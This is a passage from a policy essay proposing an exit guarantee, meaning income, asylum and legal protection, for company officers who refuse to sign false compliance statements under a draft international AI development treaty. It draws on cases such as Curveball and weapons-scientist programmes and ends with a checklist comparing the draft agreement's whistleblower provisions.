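The agreement could reduce the financial cost of refusing by requiring developers to place signers' unvested shares with a trustee in another country. The trustee would release the shares if the officer refused to sign and then lost the job. This would work fairly well for a company in San Francisco. But a Chinese developer might obey an order to cancel the shares, and they could become worthless anyway if the government punished the company for the officer's refusal.

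#### Claims by the old employer

The old employer may try to stop Lin from working for a competitor. California generally refuses to enforce agreements not to compete, but Chinese law allows them for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of secrecy. They can last up to two years after the employee leaves, and the employer must pay compensation during that time. A court in the haven state might not enforce such an agreement, but a cautious new employer could still wait for it to expire before hiring Lin.

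Trade-secret law applies in both places. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded files before leaving in 2016 and was soon running Uber's competing project. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, though President Trump pardoned him before he served any of it. Lin should take no files, although the employer could still claim that Lin was using secrets from memory.

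American law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official to report a suspected crime. It does not protect disclosures to a foreign verifier. A haven state could pass a law barring claims over anything an officer told the verifier. The law should not excuse an officer who gave the same information to a new employer, because the guarantee would then pay for ordinary theft.

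#### Reputation

The damage to Lin's reputation is harder to insure. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged corporate frauds in the United States in a 2010 paper. When a named employee had exposed the fraud, that employee was fired, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed in 82 per cent of cases. Those employees had all disclosed something, so an officer who silently refused to sign might do better. But Lin would have no public story to explain the departure, and a recruiter who called the old employer would hear only its version.

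Allan McDonald, who refused to sign off on the Challenger launch, led the redesign of the shuttle's booster rockets after the accident had proved him right. If an illegal training run stays secret, nobody can prove Lin right.

#### Researchers and compliance staff

Some signers will be researchers, and others will be compliance managers or lawyers. A researcher's skills are useful in almost any country, at least until the methods change. Only a tiny group can expect developers to compete to hire them. In a 2025 interview quoted in the notes to *Article IX*, David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with the enormous computing budget needed to develop a frontier model.

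Compliance work is tied more closely to one country than technical work is. A manager in Hangzhou may know Chinese regulations and the officials who apply them, which is of little use to an employer in Toronto. A lawyer who moves abroad may have to qualify again. But someone who has prepared compliance statements knows where a developer keeps its records and how it might hide something in them. Auditors would value that knowledge, which goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of training methods.

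Researchers and compliance managers need different kinds of support. A payment of $200,000 a year would replace two-thirds of the income of a compliance manager who earns $300,000, but less than 7 per cent of the income of a researcher who earns $3 million. The researcher would probably find another job sooner, while the manager might need the payment for years.

An agreement could therefore get more refusals for the same money by designating signers whose pay the guarantee can replace. It shouldn't go too far down the pay scale, because a lab can more easily hide a secret programme from a modestly paid compliance manager.

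### Four possible employers

Lin could look for work at a rival developer, a university, a neutral research institute or the verifier itself.

| Employer | Likely pay | Best suited to | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Closest to the old job | Leading researchers | Trade-secret claims and suspicion of poaching |
| University | Much lower | Researchers who can publish and teach | Many posts for exiles are temporary |
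| Neutral institute | Set by the governments that fund it | Researchers and compliance staff | Funders can leave |
| Verifier | Similar to other international bodies | Compliance staff and technical managers | The refusal may look bought |

A rival developer could hire Lin within weeks and would ask the fewest questions about money, but taking that job would make it easy for Lin's government to describe the refusal as talent poaching. Lin might be unable to do the old job anyway. *Article IX* suggests that the verifier could monitor the employment and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted research, so that they don't resume it elsewhere. If Lin had taken a new name, the verifier would need to keep its record of that name very secure.

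A university job would look more innocent and would let a researcher publish again. But permanent posts are scarce, hiring for them can take most of a year, and few departments have an obvious place for a compliance manager. Existing programmes for threatened academics mainly arrange temporary positions. The Scholar Rescue Fund, run by the Institute of International Education in New York, has offered one-year fellowships of up to $25,000, which the host university is expected to match. A haven state could instead pay for a ten-year post, which would make it easier for a university to accept the officer.

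A neutral institute could employ both kinds of signer to study how to verify AI agreements. Several governments might fund it, as with the Moscow centre, but none should have a veto over whom it hires. It should also employ many people who have never refused to sign anything. Otherwise a job there would identify someone as a refuser, and the work might do little more than keep exiles busy.

Skilled people notice when an employer has invented work for them. Some American programmes to convert Soviet weapons factories steered them towards making cheap consumer goods. According to the Arms Control Association, one scientist compared this to asking nuclear weapons scientists at Los Alamos to make baby diapers. The National Research Council thought international recognition could reassure weapons scientists that their work mattered, which may partly explain why research grants were more welcome.

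The institute's weakness would be its dependence on government funding. The United States provided nearly half of the Moscow centre's project money. If a neutral institute lost a funder of that size, it would have to dismiss people who could not go home. Funders could guard against this by paying several years in advance or by endowing the institute.

Lin's knowledge would be most useful to the verifier. *Article IX* proposes placing auditors inside high-risk organisations, and a former signer would know what to ask. But if refusing to sign led to a job with the verifier, the home government could say that the verifier had paid for the refusal. The verifier should therefore have no part in promising the job, and should wait a year or two before hiring any former signer. It should also keep the officer away from cases involving their own country. There is a precedent in nuclear inspection,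 where a state can reject particular inspectors the IAEA proposes to send.

For most officers, a guaranteed income with a free choice of employer would probably be better than a guaranteed job. A leading researcher could join a developer and stop drawing the income, while a compliance manager could retrain or wait for a post at the verifier. The institute would then be a fallback for officers who wanted to work but could not find a suitable job. The haven state could promise a place at the institute in writing, which it can't do for a job at a private company.

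### What it would cost

The cost depends on how many officers refuse and how much of their old income the guarantee replaces, and both figures are guesses. If an agreement covered 30 developers with five signers each, or 150 people, and 5 per cent refused in an average year, the guarantee would cover 7.5 households a year, or 30 people if each household had four members.

A payment of $2 million per household would provide $200,000 a year for ten years, twice the living allowance assumed earlier for the bank fund. Covering a year's refusals at that level would cost $15 million. At $20 million per household, which might replace a large part of a senior researcher's salary and shares, the cost would be $150 million.

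A group of rich countries could afford either version. The United States alone spent around $1.65 billion in the 2013 budget year on securing and eliminating dangerous weapons and materials and on related work such as redirecting scientists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. The cheaper version would cost less than 1 per cent of that, and the more expensive one about 9 per cent. For comparison, $15 million would have paid about 3,100 senior weapons scientists to work full time for a year at the Moscow centre's top rate.

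If each household's $2 million is spread over ten years, the guarantee pays out only $1.5 million in its first year but $15 million in its tenth, when 75 households are receiving support. A government that budgeted only for the first year would soon look for ways to stop paying.

The reserve also needs to cover a year with many refusals, which would cost far more than the average year. Most signers will never be ordered to lie, so there may be no refusals for a decade and then many at once. If one government ordered 50 signers at ten developers to lie in the same quarter and 20 refused, the cost would be $40 million at the lower rate and $400 million at the higher one.

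Paying everyone $20 million would be wasteful. A compliance manager on $300,000 a year would receive more than 60 years' pay, and voters might reasonably object to making foreign executives rich. But $2 million might not persuade a researcher with $6 million in unvested shares. The haven state could promise every household $2 million and also compensate proven losses up to a limit. If two households in an average year received $20 million each and the other 5.5 received $2 million each, the total would be $51 million.

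The compensation formula would need to be fixed in writing before any officer refuses to sign. Shares in a private AI company have no daily market price, and their value can halve during a dispute over what they are worth. The fund could use the price from the company's last sale of shares before the refusal. Officers could then estimate their compensation without telling anyone they were thinking of leaving.

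## False claims, talent recruitment and state consent

An exit guarantee that offers $2 million and a foreign residence permit would attract some people who had never been ordered to lie. It could also help one government recruit another's experts, which gives even an honest government a reason to reject it.

### Curveball's mobile laboratories

In November 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer, Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, flew to Munich on a tourist visa and applied for asylum. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, he first said he had embezzled government money and faced prison or worse in Iraq. At a refugee centre near Nuremberg, he changed his story and claimed to have led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons. Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, and American officials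 gave him the code name Curveball.

The BND gave him a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money that he didn't need a job. His wife later joined him from Iraq, and the family became German citizens in 2008, according to The Week's *Exposed*.

The trucks did not exist. The US Defense Intelligence Agency sent 95 reports of his claims to the CIA's weapons analysts without checking his background. The Germans would not let American officials question him, so the analysts judged him mainly by how plausible his technical details were. When one analyst said she had confirmed many of them on the internet, a colleague replied that the source had probably found them there too. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the trucks used, but analysts speculated that it was a temporary structure Iraq had put up to deceive them. The CIA also thought three other sources supported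 his story, but all three turned out to be frauds.

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, said he warned the agency's leaders before US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The leaders denied this, but *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) found their denials hard to reconcile with the other evidence.

Three days after Powell's speech, UN inspectors searched the warehouse for three and a half hours. They found a solid wall where the trucks were supposed to enter, and their samples contained no trace of germs. The invasion began less than six weeks later. After the invasion, investigators found a personnel file showing that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed to have started work on the trucks. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004.

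CIA officials believed Janabi (Curveball) had simply wanted a German visa. German officials said he largely stopped cooperating in 2001, after he got asylum, and a CIA manager remarked in December 2002 that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement. In 2011 he admitted to the Guardian that he had lied, but he gave a different explanation (republished by Common Dreams, 2011). He said he already had asylum when a German official first asked about his work, according to the International Business Times' *Janabi (Curveball) admits to lying about Iraqi biological weapons program*. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said, as quoted in Arab News' *Iraqi defector fabricated WMD intelligence* (2011).

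He had good reason to claim a political motive rather than a selfish one, and the timing of his cooperation fits the visa explanation better. But he may have had both motives. A haven state that stops rewarding information will discourage people who lie for a visa, but it may not deter someone who lies to bring down a government.

### Paying for proof or protecting a refusal

A haven state could pay only for claims that prove true. The State Department's *Rewards for Justice* describes a programme that offers rewards for information that prevents or resolves terrorist attacks. The programme offered up to $25 million for information leading to Osama bin Laden's capture, so an informant who made up a hiding place would get nothing.

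But an officer in danger can't wait for confirmation. If Curveball had been telling the truth and Germany had withheld protection until inspectors confirmed his account, he would have waited three years. The inspectors needed only an afternoon at the warehouse, and most of the wait was because there were no UN weapons inspectors in Iraq until November 2002.

The draft superintelligence agreement has a similar weakness. A challenge inspection (a search of a suspected site at short notice) would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If Lin reported a secret Chinese programme, China could block the inspection that might prove Lin right. If a rule protected only informants whose reports were confirmed, China would then also be deciding whether Lin got protection.

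A refusal to sign is much easier to confirm, because the verifier knows who was due to sign and when. It can spot a missing signature the same day without judging what Lin knows, so Lin would gain nothing by inventing a secret training run.

The drawback is that a missing signature is weak evidence of non-compliance, because an officer might refuse to sign a true statement in order to emigrate. Suppose the verifier is 80 per cent confident that a developer complies, and a particular officer would refuse to sign a false statement one time in ten. The table shows how a refusal should change that confidence, depending on how often the officer would refuse to sign a true statement.

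| Chance of refusing a true statement | Probability of cheating after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% |
| 1 in 20 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 20%, the same as before |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a very generous guarantee could be counterproductive. A larger payment might persuade more officers to refuse to sign false statements, but if it also persuades enough of them to refuse to sign true ones, the verifier can learn less from each refusal.

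The agreement could require officers to serve for a year before they qualify, so that nobody takes the job just to leave with a payout. Paying for proven losses up to a limit, instead of a large flat sum, would also make an unnecessary refusal less attractive. Some people would still abuse the guarantee. If 2 per cent of 150 signers refused true statements each year, three households would qualify, costing $6 million at the lower rate of $2 million each. That seems a tolerable price for protecting honest officers immediately.

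Acting on a false accusation could do far more harm. Under the draft agreement, a country with "credible evidence" of an illegal superintelligence programme could, as a last resort, sabotage it or attack its hardware. When an officer leaves a statement unsigned, the verifier should interview the other signers, check the developer's records and perhaps request an inspection. Neither the missing signature nor an unsupported story from that officer should ever count as credible evidence.

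The guarantee should not include a reward for information, because that would help the home government claim that the officer was paid to refuse. The haven state could still pay a separate reward later if the information proves correct.

### Recruiting a rival's researchers

Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the notes to their draft agreement, writing that compensating whistleblowers "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Yet they cite Project Overcast, a secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a precedent for controlling researchers by paying them well. A Chinese official who read about that programme alongside the asylum clause could reasonably be suspicious of the clause's purpose.

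In a post on how the agreement could work without every country, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the group behind the draft, warns that even a few researchers who move to a country outside the agreement could greatly strengthen that country's AI programme. The team proposes that a duty not to assist banned research should apply to researchers wherever they go, and that member countries should fund places for former AI developers in safer research. It also supports asylum for people who expose violations.

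These positions are compatible if officers move only between member countries and don't resume banned work. But China would still worry about losing people to the United States, a fellow member. If the agreement only limited frontier development, an American developer could immediately employ Lin on work that remained legal. Under a complete halt, the developer would gain little from Lin until the agreement collapsed, when former Chinese division heads would become very useful.

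#### A ban on frontier work

A fixed ban on frontier work would make the guarantee less useful to recruiters. Suppose a developer in California privately encouraged Lin to refuse to sign a true statement, collect the benefits and then take a job with the developer. If Lin had to wait two years, much of what Lin knew about the old employer's methods would be out of date by then. The ban should apply to employers too, since a haven state can inspect a company more easily than it can monitor everything an exile does at home.

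However, the ban would make exile worse for honest officers. In the earlier model, Lin needed at least an 87.5 per cent chance of getting out. If the ban raised Lin's loss from exile from 20 to 25, the required chance would rise to 93 per cent. Compensation could reduce that effect, though a researcher might care more about missing two years of work than about the pay. A two-year ban with an exception for safety and verification research seems a reasonable compromise, since a ten-year ban would end many careers.

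#### A neutral haven

A country without a leading AI developer would have less use for Lin's knowledge, and accepting Lin would look less like poaching. But a small neutral country may be less able to resist pressure from Beijing or Washington. It also couldn't promise China that Lin would stay forever without, in effect, detaining Lin. Lin might move to California after the two-year ban, and the Chinese government would probably regard that as delayed recruitment.

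#### Limits on debriefing

The agreement could limit questions to whether the statement was false, who demanded it and where the verifier could find evidence. It could exclude training methods and model weights unless the verifier needed them to confirm the violation. This would also help prevent another Curveball, because an officer who can't trade technical details for better treatment has less reason to embellish them.

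The draft would make such limits hard to keep. Its technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. American intelligence would therefore get any explanation Lin gave of how a secret Chinese model worked, and the Chinese government would get the name of any colleague Lin identified as having helped. The draft also contains a promise to protect whistleblowers' identities, but no explanation of how that fits with the duty to share everything. The sharing rule should exempt identities, as well as technical details unrelated to the violation.

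Nobody outside the haven state would know if an intelligence officer spoke unofficially with Lin over dinner. A lawyer chosen by Lin could attend formal interviews, and the verifier could keep a recording, but these measures would protect Lin better than they would reassure China.

An intelligence agency might also use the guarantee to recruit spies. It could ask an officer to supply secrets for two years, then refuse to sign and leave legally under the guarantee. Excluding anyone who had secretly worked for a foreign agency would discourage this, but the home government could then accuse every officer who refused of spying. The haven state should therefore require proof before excluding anyone and protect the officer while it investigates. The home government could also tell a loyal officer to refuse and then report from inside the haven state, so the haven state should not give officers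 access to secrets just because they refused to sign.

#### The same rights for American officers

Every party's signers should have the same rights. The United States would have to let an officer from San Francisco leave under the guarantee, even for a country the US government disliked. This would give American negotiators their own reason to want strict limits on recruitment and debriefing.

Even if American and Chinese officers had equal rights under the guarantee, most people using it could come from China, because an American officer who refuses to sign can often stay at home, while a Chinese officer may have to leave. Beijing would probably anticipate this. Equal rights are still worth having because they protect the occasional American who needs to leave, but they only partly answer China's objection.

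### What a government's rejection reveals

A government that intends to comply might still reject the clause because it fears espionage, the loss of researchers or public embarrassment. Suppose other countries are 80 per cent confident that a government will comply. If 60 per cent of governments that intend to comply and 90 per cent of those that intend to cheat would reject the clause, a rejection lowers that confidence only to 73 per cent.

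Now suppose that limits on recruitment persuaded more of the honest governments to accept the clause, so that only 20 per cent of them would reject it. A rejection would then lower confidence to 47 per cent. The limits would make it harder for a cheating government to pass off its rejection as a respectable objection, though it could still accept the clause and try to undermine it.

#### Earlier disarmament proposals

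History provides little evidence about how governments would respond to such a clause. In 1958 two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, published *World Peace Through World Law*, a plan for UN-supervised disarmament that included rewards and asylum for informants. World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan* describes it as a carefully drafted set of amendments to the UN Charter that came very late to use the opportunity created by the Allied victory in 1945.

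Governments never adopted the plan, but they may have objected to parts of it unrelated to asylum for informants. It would also have abolished the Security Council veto and made a world police force the only military force.

Lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners drafted the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, which Costa Rica circulated at the UN in 1997. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted a revised version in 2007. The convention would have banned nuclear weapons and protected people who reported violations, including by giving them a right to asylum.

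The UN General Assembly repeatedly called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention. China voted for those resolutions, while the United States, Russia, Britain and France generally voted against them. The votes were about negotiating the abolition of nuclear weapons and did not commit anyone to the model convention's text, so they do not show that China favoured asylum for informants.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017, has no asylum clause for informants, although no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations. Even governments eager to ban the weapons evidently didn't consider the protection essential. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the older Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own government. A diplomat could therefore reject an exit guarantee simply because it was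 unfamiliar.

### Choosing signers who can't leave

A cheating government might find it easier to accept the guarantee and appoint signers who won't use it. It could choose people who believe in the secret programme, or people who would never leave their frail parents. The earlier proposal to require spouses and children to be abroad at the signing would not help an officer whose mother is in a nursing home in Hangzhou.

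The verifier could instead choose signers at random. Suppose a developer has 40 senior staff who know enough to sign, and ten of them would be willing and able to leave. If the government picks the five signers, it can avoid all ten, whereas a random draw has a 78 per cent chance of including at least one.

The government would still influence who reached those 40 posts, and it could keep the secret programme away from most of them. A draw would also make the exit harder to prepare, because the haven state would have to approve all 40 households in advance instead of five. Drawing the names once a year would at least give the chosen officers time to arrange papers and consult a lawyer. I think a draw is worth the extra work, since a guarantee would be close to worthless if the government picked five people because they were unable to leave.

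### Acting without the home state's consent

A haven state can offer legal status, resettlement and income under its own laws, without the other government's consent. The United States made such a promise to Iraqi scientists. In December 2002, Gollust reported in *U-S-Iraq Asylum* that the United States was ready to help those who came forward with evidence about weapons programmes. American officials also gave UN inspectors 80 to 100 names and pressed them to invite about two dozen scientists to Cyprus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*.

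The offer might have helped someone who had already reached Cyprus, but it couldn't get a family out of Baghdad.

*Political Asylum For Whistleblowers*, from the American advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, argues that US protections and rewards are available to whistleblowers abroad. Those protections and rewards may encourage someone with useful information, but Lin would still have to get out of China before applying for asylum.

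A haven state acting alone could help most if officers signed their compliance statements in Geneva. Lin could refuse to sign there, and the haven state could admit Lin under its own law even if China had rejected the exit clause. The verifier would need authority to confirm to the haven state that Lin had refused, preferably under a general rule that China had accepted with the rest of the agreement. Without that authority, the haven state would have to rely on Lin's own account.

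Announcing the offer could also lead the Chinese government to tighten its travel controls, replace doubtful signers or stop sending them to Geneva. A haven state could make the offer look less like recruitment by covering every nationality, adopting the two-year ban and limiting debriefings, but it couldn't make China believe its motives were innocent. A unilateral guarantee would still be better than having no law ready when an officer asks for help, as long as officials don't tell people in Hangzhou that it solves the problem of leaving China.

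### A checklist for a draft guarantee

Lin's lawyer could use this checklist to judge a draft guarantee. The last column applies it to the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, which has whistleblower provisions meant for people who disclose violations.

| Item | What Lin needs | The draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A missing signature that the verifier can confirm the same day | Credible information about a violation or another extinction risk |
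| Coverage | Every named signer in every member country, and relatives the state could threaten | Whistleblowers, and relatives and close associates who help or are at risk |
| Timing | Legal status approved before the first statement is due, and help from the moment of refusal | No deadline for granting asylum |
| Administrator | A named haven state and an office independent of intelligence agencies | All member countries, with none assigned to a particular person |
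| Funding | Money already set aside, with a written formula for lost pay and shares | No fund, though the notes mention compensation as an option |
| Secrecy limits | Questions limited to the violation, and identities withheld from the home government | A promise to protect identities, but also a duty to give the United States and China all information |
| Appeal | An independent tribunal, with payments continuing until it decides | A dispute process that only member countries can start |
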